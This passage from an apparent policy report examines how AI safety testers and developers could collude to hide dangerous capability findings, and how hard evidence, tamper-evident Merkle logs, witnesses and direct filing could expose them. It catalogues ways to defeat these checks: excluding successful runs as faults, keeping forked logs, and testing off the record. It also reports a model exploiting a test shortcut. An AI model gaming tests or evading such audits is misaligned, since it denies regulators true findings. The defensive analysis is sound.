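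If the supervisor doesn't mind risk, the principal does as well as if it had received her hint directly, so hard evidence could add nothing. If she does mind risk, the principal has to compensate her for bearing it. Her soft information still has some value unless she knows the agent's costs exactly, in which case she and the agent can agree on the best lie in every case. A hint that reveals nothing about those costs has no value either, so she is most useful when her hint is informative but imperfect. A regulator relying on soft evidence could therefore lose by making a test more accurate.

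Baliga's result relies on bribes losing value, so it is compatible with this one. In *A Theory of Supervision with Endogenous Transaction Costs*, Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort found that their soft-evidence contract matches the one from a simple hard-evidence model with costly side payments. The supervisor's ignorance makes bribery inefficient, much as a low k does.

A principal may also be able to keep the parties ignorant on purpose, which can overcome collusion completely, according to *Sweet Lemons* (von Negenborn and Pollrich, 2020). In Pollrich's seminar summary, the principal sets payments at random, tells only the supervisor what they are, and then asks both parties for their reports. An AI regulator could try this only if it set the tester's pay and the tester could not prove the terms to the developer.

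### The nearest fit for AI tests

AI tests rarely give either an exact answer or none at all, because the result depends on elicitation and scoring. Cont's model is therefore the closest fit, and its results favour hard evidence.

It also requires a stricter standard of hardness than a match between the tester's files and the developer's server log. Cont separates evidence that nobody can forge from evidence that the supervisor can forge with the agent's help. When signals can be wrong, the principal does no better with the second kind than with soft evidence. A trajectory that has to match the developer's log is of the second kind, because a tester could not fake it alone but could work with the developer to fake both the trajectory and the log. To prevent side deals, a regulator needs some check that the tester and developer do not jointly control. Kessler's finding that collusion adds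 no cost when the evidence concerns conduct likewise assumes that nobody can forge that evidence.

Cont's analysis fits AI testing only loosely. Cont's supervisor is equally likely to misjudge either kind of agent, whereas a test with too little elicitation mostly errs by missing what a model can do. False reassurance is therefore probably even easier to pass off as an honest mistake. Cont also assumes that the agent knows its own productivity, but a developer may not know what its model can do until somebody tests it.

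This uncertainty weakens Baliga's scheme too, because the developer may be unable to confirm what the tester concluded. Even if both are honest, they could read the same trajectories differently. If a regulator withheld the tester's fee and blocked the launch whenever they disagreed, it would punish both for honest differences and give them a reason to agree on their answers beforehand.

The remedy of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues is no easier to apply. Few small nonprofits could risk a charge of $1.2 million. Also, the supervisor proposes the side deal in their model, while in AI testing the developer usually has more bargaining power. They argue that the principal can offset the agent's bargaining power as long as the supervisor keeps some. If the agent has all the bargaining power, their result also depends on what the supervisor infers when the agent rejects a deal.

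Favours can be valuable enough to push k above one, the maximum that Baliga and Cont assume, and hard evidence does not solve this problem. If k were 1.5 in Baliga's example, the reward would be $3 million with either kind of evidence, more than the $2 million it saves. A regulator trying to prevent a disaster might still pay it. The models also leave out the cost of making evidence hard, which a regulator would have to weigh against any saving in rewards.

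The table shows who gains from hard evidence under each set of assumptions.

| Assumptions | Who gains from hard evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Signals are exact or absent, the quantity is fixed, and the agent wants to hide a finding | Nobody | Baliga |
| Signals can be wrong and output can vary | The principal | Cont |
| The agent needs a favourable finding to get better terms | The principal | Chiou |
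| The low-cost agent has much better outside options, in Baliga's setting | The principal | Chiou |
| The supervisor wants to impress future employers with a finding that hurts the agent | Nobody | Chiou |
| The supervisor wants to impress them with a finding that helps the agent | The principal | Chiou |
| The supervisor is unsure of the agent's costs and doesn't mind risk | Nobody | Faure-Grimaud and colleagues |
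| Both know the agent's costs and bribes lose no value | The principal, since hard evidence keeps some value in Tirole's 1986 model | Faure-Grimaud and colleagues; Tirole |

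## What happened elsewhere when inspectors lost control of the records

The models predict when hard evidence should save a regulator money, but they cannot show how much people really hide, or what they try next when hiding gets harder. Economists have measured both in China and India, where reformers took record-keeping away from people who had reasons to distort the records. Pollution figures became more accurate, and teachers came to work more often. Nurses did too, but only for about six months, until the local health administration undid the scheme without altering the time stamps.

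### Air readings that officials could no longer edit

China's central government judged local officials partly on air quality but relied on those same officials for the readings. The most important readings were for PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across. Local bureaus could leave out the dirtiest hours or days, or record lower numbers, and the central government did not check the data. There was no separate tester, so the closest equivalent in AI is a developer that reports its own results.

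The government connected the monitoring stations in stages, up to 2014, to a network that sent it readings in real time and published them hourly. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied 654 stations in 123 cities and found that reported PM10 rose by 35% as soon as the stations were automated and stayed higher.

Their method, called a regression discontinuity design, compares readings just before and just after each city's switch. Weather and seasons affect pollution, but they should not produce a jump on the day of the switch in city after city. The researchers fitted a line to the readings on each side of that day, giving more weight to the nearest days, and measured the gap between the two lines. In their working paper of the same title (2019), the gap is about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with an average of 99.5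 after automation.

Other measurements suggest that the air did not become dirtier when reported pollution jumped at the switch. Satellite measurements of haze, which local officials could not alter, showed no jump, and neither did weather data or the readings that US consulates took in five of the cities. The stations kept the same PM10 instruments, so new equipment cannot explain the difference. Sulphur dioxide showed no clear jump and nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%. Officials had less reason to hide either gas, because PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90% of the time.

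Cities could switch before their deadline, so officials might have picked a clean season to disguise the jump. In the 84 cities that switched on the deadline, the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms. To see whether the rise lasted, the researchers compared stations that switched in January 2013 with the nearest stations that were not due to switch for another year. Reported PM10 was roughly 24% to 32% higher in the year after the switch, though the estimate for the second half of that year is imprecise.

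Of the 74 cities with good enough data to examine separately, 33 had a statistically clear increase, and in 12 the estimated increase was more than 75 micrograms. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) describes manipulation as widespread, which is fair, but 41 of the 74 cities showed no clear sign of it. Under-reporting was more common in poorer cities and in more polluted ones.

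The study can't isolate the effect of taking the records away from officials, because the new system changed several things at once. It published readings immediately, flagged stations whose readings differed from those of nearby stations, and required at least 20 hours of data for a daily figure instead of 12. The researchers checked that the stricter data requirement alone could not have produced the jump. Officials could also still interfere with the air near the monitors. Chinese media reported people spraying water in front of them, though the researchers thought this was less common than selective or false reporting.

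### Auditors whose readings someone else repeated

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, much as AI developers usually choose their testers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

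Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. An engineering college then repeated a random 20% of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the college's, ranging from about $700 for the least accurate to $1,050 for the most accurate half.

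Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories still under the old system, without telling the regulator the results. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories were above the limit for suspended particles, but the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors' readings also bunched suspiciously just below the limit. The table shows the share of particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

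| System | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced that share by about 80%. Factories also cut their pollution by 28%, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre that runs experiments on anti-poverty policy.

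The experiment can't show how much of this came from the repeat readings alone, because every factory in the reformed group got the whole package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. The 80% figure also comes from the last season of the second year, when the accuracy bonus was already in place.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. So the change can't be explained simply by the reform attracting more honest auditors.

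Higher pay is also unlikely to explain the result by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about $520 more than inventing the numbers, while the new fee was only about $420 more than the old one. An auditor who cared only about money and expected no checks could have taken the extra fee and kept inventing readings. Random assignment alone is also an unlikely explanation, because it removes a reason to please the factory without giving the auditor a reason to take measurements.

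There is some separate evidence on the effect of the bonus. Auditors in the reformed group reported more pollution than those in the other group from the start, and their readings rose by a further quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. Auditors under the old system understated pollution by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, so this was a large increase. But the bonus began for everyone in the reformed group at the same time, so the estimate assumes that nothing else changed their reports at the turn of the year.

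The repeats were therefore probably necessary, but they might have achieved little alone. The researchers argue that factories still free to choose their auditors would have preferred lenient ones. Neither the factory nor its auditor controlled the repeats, as Cont's analysis requires. The colleges audited a different class of factory and could not compete for this work.

The reform did nothing about missing reports. About 30% of factories in the reformed group filed no audit in either year, much the same as before, even though the regulator could legally close a factory for this. Some claimed to be exempt, some had closed or changed products, and others risked a penalty. An AI regulator that repeated a sample of the tests it received would likewise learn nothing about tests that went unreported.

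### Cameras for teachers and time clocks for nurses

Seva Mandir, a nongovernmental organisation in Rajasthan, India, ran village schools where teachers were absent about 40% of the time. *Monitoring Works* (Duflo and Hanna, 2005), an early paper on its attempt to reduce absences, describes how the organisation gave cameras to the teachers in 60 schools chosen at random from 120. A child photographed the teacher and the other pupils at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped each photograph with a date and time that the teacher could not change. Teachers' pay depended on how many days of attendance the photographs proved.

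In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) report that teacher absence fell by 21 percentage points compared with the other schools, and that pupils' test scores rose. Because the cameras and the new pay were introduced together, the experiment does not show the effect of cameras alone. In a 2010 draft of the article, they used a model of teachers' choices to argue that the money could explain the whole difference. The cameras still mattered, because the organisation could not have reliably paid teachers for attendance without proof of it.

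*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) examines what happened when Seva Mandir then tried something similar with government nurses in Udaipur district. At 33 randomly chosen health centres with a single nurse, the nurse had to sign a register and stamp it with a locked, password-protected machine three times every Monday. Another 39 centres served as a comparison. A nurse absent on more than half the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and would be suspended after a second such month. Seva Mandir collected the registers and counted the absences.

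Monitors measured attendance independently of the registers by making unannounced visits and taking time-stamped photographs. From May to October 2006, they found nurses present on 59% of Monday visits to the monitored centres, compared with 30% elsewhere. After adjusting for the timing of visits, the researchers put the difference at 27.9 percentage points. From November 2006 to June 2007, attendance was 43% in both groups. By July 2007, the monitored nurses were less likely to be present than the others.

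A parallel scheme ran at 16 centres where a second nurse worked on a yearly contract. It stayed effective for longer, but it too had almost no effect by the end.

The official records hid this decline. In the data for the second nurses, days marked present fell, but days marked absent did not rise. Instead, more days were recorded as "exempt days" or "machine problems". A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp until she had a working one, and some machines looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall. She could also delay the repair by staying away when the monitor came.

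A nurse could claim an exempt day for a meeting, a survey or immunization work, and her supervisors at a larger health centre were supposed to verify the claim before deducting any pay. Banerjee and colleagues confirmed that the number of official meetings had not risen. The increase in exempt days came from claims of field work, which nobody could check. When they asked for a list of the exemptions that supervisors had granted, the district office had none and the supervisors would not share theirs. The researchers could not tell whether the supervisors were granting false exemptions or ignoring false claims, but either way the nurses kept their pay.

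Seva Mandir sent the district's chief health officer graphs of the rising exemptions. He had announced the penalties himself, but the nurses were pressing him to end them. Exemptions let the health administration drop the penalties in practice while following the rules on paper, so the head of the district, who had wanted the scheme, had no grounds to discipline anyone.

### From the record to the exemption

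Seva Mandir provided similar recording equipment for the teachers and the nurses, but different people decided how to use the records. Seva Mandir ran the schools and controlled the teachers' pay. For the nurses, it controlled only the register, while government officials decided which absences counted and whether to deduct pay. The two groups also differed in other ways. For example, many of the nurses had secure government jobs. The comparison is therefore suggestive, but not a clean test of who should decide.

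J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* goes too far in concluding that such schemes quickly fail "if supervisors are given any discretion" over the incentives. Gujarat's regulator kept its discretion over how to punish factories, and its reform still worked for the two years of the experiment. The nurses' supervisors, however, could cancel the effect of a particular record, had little reason to enforce it, and did not have to show anyone their decisions.

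A tester of AI models can use an exemption in the same way. Suppose it makes 500 attempts at a hacking task and 10 succeed. It then excludes 40 attempts as technical faults, including all 10 successes, and reports no successes in 460 valid attempts. Every trajectory still exists, unaltered. A regulator cannot simply ban exclusions, because some are proper. METR, for example, removed runs in which GPT-5.4 had exploited a shortcut in the test. The tester might also call a successful attempt out of scope, or the developer might say that the tested version was not representative.

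If the tester can exclude a successful run at no cost, and nobody will question the exclusion, the reward needed to prevent collusion in the earlier example rises from $2 million back to $5 million, however secure the log is. A secure log also does not help if the developer can persuade an official to overlook a result. Paying the tester more would not help in that case either, because the developer now has to win over the official instead.

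Counting exclusions would help a regulator notice the problem, just as Seva Mandir's graphs showed the rise in exempt days. Someone who gains nothing from leniency must then be able to reject exclusions. Setting a rule in advance can also reduce how much that person has to decide. From September 2007, Seva Mandir required nurses to bring a broken machine to a nearby office and collect it within three days, so they could no longer delay the repair by staying away. The researchers thought this might solve the problem, but they had no results yet.

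### What carries over to AI testing

The Chinese and Indian findings support sending raw AI test results straight to the regulator and repeating some test runs. They best support checks on what a tester did, such as how many attempts it made, because a regulator can verify this much as the monitors checked attendance. But the nurses' centres treated no more patients when attendance improved, and half-hearted attempts would likewise reveal little about a model.

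Measuring a dangerous capability is harder than measuring PM10, which has a physical definition, so two working instruments in the same place should give similar readings. A model's score also depends on how the tester elicits the capability. If a second tester gets a higher score than the first, the first may have hidden something or may have used a weaker method. A bonus like Gujarat's, which rewards agreement with the repeat test, could penalize a tester for finding an ability that the second team missed. It would make more sense where both teams had to use the same model version, tasks and settings.

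The pollution researchers also had far more data than an AI regulator is likely to have. The bunching just below the limit was obvious across hundreds of factories, but a single reading there would have proved nothing. The jump in China was found in daily readings from 654 stations, some of which showed no change. A regulator that receives a few reports a year, each using different tests, could not find such a pattern and would have to examine individual cases.

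It would also have nothing like the satellite. Outsiders can access an unreleased model only through the developer, so they have no independent measurement to compare with a suspicious report. They can test the model after its release, but by then users will already have been exposed to any hidden danger.

Gujarat offered unusually good conditions for reform. 3ie, which helped fund the study, points to the state's history of court-monitored pollution regulation, its active citizens, and broad agreement, even among factories and auditors, that the old audits did not work. The regulator also had real power, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the factories in the sample at least once. AI testing in the United States, by contrast, is still mostly voluntary.

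The sums at stake in Gujarat were also much smaller than they could be in AI testing. The most accurate auditors earned only about $350 more per audit than the least accurate. Before the reform, the regulator had barely used the audits, so factories may have had little reason to pay much for a false one. A developer facing a delay that would cost $10 million could offer a tester far more than $350 to hide a finding, and a bonus of Gujarat's size would not prevent that.

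## Recording every test run so that a missing one shows

When a factory in Gujarat filed no audit, the regulator could at least check its list and see which factory was missing. An AI regulator has no list of test runs (a run is one attempt at one task). A tester could make 500 runs, delete the 10 in which the model broke into a network, and report the other 490 without leaving a visible gap.

Five steps would make a missing run visible. The tester registers its plan and numbers the runs, commits to the tasks and scoring code, and writes each run to a log as it happens. It sends a short fingerprint of the log to outside parties at fixed times. At the end, it accounts for every run it planned, started, lost to a fault or reported.

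### Registering the plan

A tester registers a plan by giving someone else a dated copy before testing begins. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a procedure for checking claims that AI agents have made discoveries. Under this procedure, the registered plan fixes the model, tasks, tools and budgets, and the rules for validity, stopping and statistical analysis. A safety tester would also number the planned runs, say from 1 to 500, and define in advance what counts as a technical fault.

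The tester has to register its plan before the developer opens access to the model. Otherwise the tester could rehearse the test in private and then register a plan that leaves out the tasks on which the model did alarmingly well. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows that registering this early is practical, at least with public models. Its researchers tried their protocol on 14 existing models, registered it on 25 March 2026, and then applied it to six models released afterwards. They had fixed in advance which future models would qualify.

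Reporting standards only partly ask for this. To earn full credit under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the disclosure list for chemical and biological testing, a model report must state whether the testers registered how they would interpret possible results, either publicly or with a credible third party. As worded, a report stating that they had not would seem to qualify. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) present a system that gathers published test results but leaves advance commitments to separate registration systems. They also found that 96.5% of the entries they gathered lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result, so even with a registered plan, readers could seldom have checked a result fully against it.

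Test plans usually change during testing. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), a study whose software includes a command for registering the plan, reports 147 logged amendments and four defective launches that the researchers stopped. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) discloses that its software scored each of 60 trained systems as it finished, although the registered plan was to wait for all 60. A regulator should therefore expect amendments and ask when the tester made each one, because an amendment logged before the runs it affects is much less suspicious than one logged afterwards.

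A rigid plan could also make testing worse. A tester may discover on the second day that a model is good at something nobody planned to test, and the tester should be free to follow that up. It can log these exploratory runs under their own numbers, which keeps them separate from the planned runs and still prevents them from disappearing.

### Committing to tasks and scoring code

If the tester published its tasks with the plan, developers could train their models on them, so it can publish a hash of the tasks instead. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. When the tester later shows the regulator its tasks, the regulator hashes them and compares the result with the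 published hash. If the tester has dropped any tasks since publishing the hash, the two won't match.

A hash can reveal the contents of a short file, because anyone can hash a list of likely guesses and look for a match. The tester prevents this by adding a long random number to the file and keeping the number secret until the tasks are revealed. Cryptographers call such a commitment binding, because the tester can't change the file afterwards, and hiding, because nobody can read the file early.

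In *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), an auditor picks a random sample of an AI system's future cases and publishes a commitment to that choice before the first case arrives. A regulator could similarly commit to which numbered runs it will read in full. The tester would not know which runs to clean up, and nobody could later persuade the regulator's staff to pick harmless ones.

Testers need to commit to the scoring code as much as to the tasks. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026) gives an example in which changing "only one terminal rule", with the observations and predictions held fixed, moved an estimated effect from about −40 percentage points to zero. Testers will sometimes have good reason to change a scoring rule, as METR did when it found that GPT-5.4 had exploited shortcuts. They can then report the score under both rules.

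### Writing each run to the log

The tester should log one entry before calling the model and another when the model responds. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes a log like this, which holds the request and raw response for every call, along with a hash of each, the time and the number of retries. The researchers could resume an interrupted run only if the log so far matched the beginning of the plan. The entry made before the call is more useful for preventing suppression, because the tester makes it without knowing how the run will turn out.

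Suppose a test has eight runs. In the simplest tamper-evident log, a hash chain, the tester hashes run 1, then hashes run 2 together with the first hash, and so on through run 8. The last hash depends on all eight runs, so if the tester deletes run 6, the remaining runs will no longer produce that hash. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recording system for AI agents, traces this idea to Haber and Stornetta, who proposed it in 1991 as a way to prove when a digital document existed.

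To check an early run in a chain, a reader has to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains with a log of four records. With eight runs, the tree has four levels:

| Level | Hashes, labelled by the runs they cover |
|---|---|
| Top | 1–8 |
| Third | 1–4, 5–8 |
| Second | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 |
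| Bottom | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

Each hash above the bottom level is the hash of the two beneath it, and the top one is the log's fingerprint. If the tester deletes run 6 and its hash, it can't reproduce hash 5–6, so it can't reproduce 5–8 or the fingerprint either.

To prove that run 6 is in the log, the tester hands over the run and a membership proof, which consists of the hashes for run 5, runs 7–8 and runs 1–4. The reader hashes run 6, combines the result with each of the three hashes in turn, and checks that the final result equals the fingerprint. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

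In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) adapted Merkle trees, which were already well known, to logs whose keeper nobody trusts. For a log of 80 million events, their prototype produced a proof of 3 KB, whereas a hash chain might have needed 800 MB. The prototype could add 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, so hashing would add little time to a test of a few thousand runs.

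The tester could still delete the trajectory of run 6 and keep its hash. Every other run would pass its membership proof, and the regulator would know that run 6 existed but not what happened in it. Crosby and Wallach accept that nobody can practically stop a dishonest log keeper from destroying records, and aim only to detect it. Such a log can raise q, the probability of detecting destruction, but cannot recover the finding. To deter the tester, the regulator would have to penalize the missing file without proof that it contained anything alarming.

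### Sending fingerprints to outside parties

If nobody else holds the fingerprint, the tester can delete run 6, renumber the others and build a valid tree of seven runs. The tester therefore has to send the fingerprint to outside parties during the test. If it sends one every hour, it can secretly rewrite only what it has logged since the last one. A fixed schedule also lets the outside parties notice when a fingerprint is late.

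Outside parties need to check that the tester has only added to the log since the last fingerprint, without changing earlier entries. Suppose the tester sends one fingerprint after four runs (hash 1–4) and another after eight. The tester also supplies hash 5–8, which the outsider combines with hash 1–4. If the result matches the new fingerprint, the first four runs are unchanged. If the tester had altered run 3, it could not find a hash that produced the new fingerprint. This is called a consistency proof, and like a membership proof, it stays short even when the log is very long.

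A tester could get around consistency proofs by keeping two logs. It might show the full log to a funder whose staff watched run 6, and one without that run to the regulator. Each log would pass every check because it would be consistent with its own earlier versions. Consistency proofs can rule out a second log only if the people who hold different fingerprints compare them, although *Right to History* (2026), which applies public logging to the actions of AI agents, states that the proofs "guarantee that the log has not forked". Crosby and Wallach suggest that readers exchange fingerprints, or that the log keeper publish each one where everybody can see it.

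Another solution is to appoint witnesses, outside parties that check each new fingerprint against the previous one and sign it, and never sign two conflicting versions. Suppose there are three witnesses and the regulator accepts a fingerprint only if two have signed it. Two conflicting versions would need four signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both. Anyone who later saw both versions could prove which witness had broken the rule.

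Witnesses don't need access to the model or the trajectories, since they receive only a few hashes. A university or another testing organisation could serve as a witness. Maniatis and Baker (2002), in *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement*, proposed linking the records of several services that do not trust one another. Testers could similarly copy each other's fingerprints into their own logs. The developer would be a poor sole witness, because it is most likely to want a run removed. Crosby and Wallach's method likewise assumes that at least one person checking the log is incorruptible.

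### Accounting for every run

At the end, the regulator compares the log with the plan and the report. In the illustration below, the tester planned 500 runs of a hacking task and reports that none of the 455 valid runs succeeded.

| Runs | Number |
|---|---|
| Planned | 500 |
| Added to replace runs that failed | 8 |
| Never started | 6 |
| Started (500 + 8 − 6) | 502 |
| Started, then lost to a technical fault | 14 |
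| Started, then stopped by the tester | 8 |
| Finished, but excluded from the score | 25 |
| Finished and included in the score | 455 |

The regulator now knows of 47 runs that started but don't appear in the score. If all of them had succeeded, the model's success rate would be 9.4% instead of zero. The regulator can narrow that range by reading the 25 finished trajectories and whatever the tester recorded of the other 22. It should also ask why six runs never started.

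The eight runs the tester stopped deserve the closest attention, because a tester who watches a run can abandon it just before the model succeeds. A log of only finished runs would never show this. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* deals with the opposite temptation, to keep restarting until an AI agent gets lucky. Under its rules, every audit that starts uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if nobody finishes it. Safety testers can likewise count every run they start. They can also let software end each run at a registered limit, such as a number of tokens, so that nobody has to decide when to stop.

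### What current tools record

Inspect, a testing framework that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed with Meridian Labs, already records much of what this accounting requires. It writes a log for every evaluation, including failed ones, and a retry creates a new log without overwriting the old one. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, when someone edits a score, the log keeps the earlier values and the editor's name and reason. By default, though, Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. A tester who expects someone to compare its log with the developer's should turn on full recording.

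These features help an honest tester keep good records but would not stop a dishonest one. UK AISI's *inspect log* describes a command that excludes runs from the score, records a reason and an author, and rewrites the file in place. The guide to log files describes no hashing or signing, so someone who can edit the file could presumably remove the exclusion from its history too. Another command, which repairs the log of a crashed test, can label unfinished runs as ended by the operator and still mark the whole log a "success". A regulator therefore needs the status of every run as well as that of the test.

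Other evaluation tools have the same weakness. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) acknowledges that its current software produces unsigned reports, which anyone who handles them could edit, and describes plans to add hashes and signatures. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services as of May 2026. Three of the four companies offered evaluation services, none of which cryptographically signed the results.

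Tamper-evident logs are further along in software that records AI agents at work. NovaFabric signs each session's record, adds a timestamp from an outside service, and enters the record in a Merkle log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) places fingerprints on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together, so outsiders don't have to trust whoever runs the recorder. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a log of decisions about what an AI system may do, but the log has no witnesses and gives readers no way to compare fingerprints.

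A tester could probably combine these parts today by running its tests in Inspect and sealing each file in a Merkle log. It would still need to add the numbered plan and the final comparison, because a sealed file doesn't show whether other runs took place.

### Runs that never reach the log

A tester can avoid all these checks by running its most revealing tests outside the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as a "non-goal" and protects only the events that reach the recorder.

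Certificate Transparency, the best-known use of Merkle logs, is a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Major browsers reject certificates that lack proof of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use. A regulator could likewise reject test results that aren't in the log. That would stop a tester from reporting a reassuring unlogged run, but not from hiding an alarming one, because a tester who hides a run doesn't need anyone to accept it.

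To find runs missing from the log, a regulator needs records kept by someone other than the tester. Ansari found that all four companies already meter the tokens in each request, mainly for billing. Suppose the 502 logged runs used an average of 2 million tokens each, about 1 billion in total, but the developer's meter shows 1.2 billion. The unlogged 200 million tokens would be enough for about 100 more runs.

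Some of the difference could be innocent, for example if the tester checked its connection or repeated requests after network errors. But if the regulator ignored differences of up to 5%, the tester could hide about 25 runs. It would be better to give the tester a separate access key that works only through the logging software. The regulator could then match the two records request by request, and the tester would have to explain any request without a log entry. Access records would also show whether the tester used the model before registering the plan.

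The weakness of metering is that the developer runs the meter. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms now in use, including metering, are ready only where the company serving the model cooperates. A developer that has made a side deal would not cooperate, and it could leave the extra requests out of its records or give the tester an unmetered account.

Records from a company outside the deal would be more convincing. If the developer serves the model from rented computers, the cloud company may have its own record of activity. The tester may also rent machines for tasks such as attacks on simulated networks. If each run needs one machine, and the cloud company's bill shows that the tester started 600 but the log lists only 502 runs, the regulator can ask what happened in the other 98. Tests that consist only of questions don't need these machines, so they leave fewer traces. None of these records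 would reveal tests that the developer ran privately on its own computers.

### False entries and lost keys

A log can preserve a false record as well as a true one. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a dishonest participant could insert garbage, and their method protects an event only after someone has entered it correctly. A tester could invent a harmless trajectory, hash it and log it on time. To catch this, a regulator would have to repeat the run or have secure hardware certify it.

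A log therefore protects much better against a side deal made after a run than against one made before it. If the tester logs an alarming run honestly and the developer offers a bribe the next day, the tester can't remove the run without leaving a gap. Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) describes a log for a similar situation, in which an attacker takes over a computer that has kept accurate records until then. The attacker can't alter or destroy the earlier entries without detection, but the method doesn't protect later ones. If the tester agrees not to look for problems in the first place, a log offers little protection, because every entry comes after the deal.

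An honest and complete log does not guarantee a sound measurement. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* used AI models as observers in two registered studies. The execution records had none of the defects a software engineer would look for, yet both studies failed the scientific threshold set in advance.

Lost or stolen keys are another problem. The tester signs each fingerprint with a secret key to show who sent it. Anyone who steals the key could sign false fingerprints in the tester's name, although the witnesses' earlier copies would still show what the log contained before the theft. The tester needs a way to cancel a stolen key, and the system in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* does not provide one.

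Losing an encryption key can be worse. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of its entries by default, which protects secret tasks and dangerous outputs. If the only key disappears, nobody can read the trajectories, even though every hash still matches. A bribed tester could destroy the evidence this way and call it an accident, so an independent party should hold a spare key, or several parties should each hold part of one.

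### When the tester holds the only copy

If the developer also kept every trajectory, a tester could not destroy a finding on their own. But testers have good reasons to object. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that a developer who logs test questions could train on them, and the test would then no longer measure how well the model handles unfamiliar problems. Questions about cyberattacks or weapons may also contain information that would be dangerous if it leaked.

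Many testers therefore ask for zero data retention, under which the developer deletes the inputs and outputs after processing them. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, compared the companies' policies on retaining testers' data. Anthropic used zero data retention for external evaluations, and OpenAI offered it on request where technically feasible. Google DeepMind and xAI said they did not log or keep testers' inputs and outputs, though Google DeepMind added that testers sometimes agreed to share them.

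The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI supports this approach. According to the institute, companies that sign it promise not to store or analyse the inputs or outputs of test runs without the evaluators' express permission. The tester and developer, who would also be the two parties to any side deal, can therefore decide between themselves whether a second copy exists. They can honestly cite confidentiality as a reason for not keeping one.

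Ordinary retention would not help a slow investigation much either. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that Google's monitoring tiers retain data for 60 or 90 days. A regulator that became suspicious four months after a test might find both copies gone, even if the tester had never asked for zero data retention.

The developer could keep a hash of each exchange and delete the text. Its server would hash the request and response together with a random number from the tester, then send the hash straight to a witness. The random number would stop anyone from using the hash to check guesses about the questions, as long as the developer deleted the number along with the text. The tester could not later deny that the exchange took place, or alter its trajectory without creating a mismatch with the hash. The agreement should also let the developer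 keep its counts of requests and tokens, which contain none of the tester's questions but help reveal runs missing from the log.

A developer that wanted to hide a run could leave out these hashes too, so the regulator would still need to compare them with the tester's log and any cloud records. The hashes also can't restore a trajectory that the tester has deleted, so somebody other than the tester or developer has to hold a copy.

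## Sending raw results straight to the regulator

If a tester deletes a trajectory, a tamper-evident log shows that something is missing but cannot restore the deleted data. Direct filing avoids this problem by giving the regulator its own copy of the raw results, either without passing them through the developer or before anyone can edit them. European rules come fairly close to requiring this, but they let the developer decide what to send.

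### What to send, who sends it and when

A summary contains only what its writer chose to include. In the earlier illustration, the tester could truthfully report no successes in 455 valid runs and never mention the other 47 runs that started. With the raw results, the regulator could rescore the runs, include the excluded ones and see how much computing effort the tester used. Other testers could check the work too. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge the quality.

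The regulator can take every trajectory or only a sample. A sample needs less storage and takes less time to read, but it can miss a rare behaviour. The regulator could also take everything, read only a sample, and go back to the rest if something looked wrong later.

If the developer sends the results, unfavorable findings pass through the party with the most reason to hide them. If the tester sends them, the developer can't edit or block the filing, but a bribed tester can still leave out a run. Requiring both to file separately would expose either one if it left out a run alone, but not if they agreed to leave out the same run. A safer method is to have the testing software copy each exchange with the model to the regulator as it happens, and to give the tester no other access to the model.

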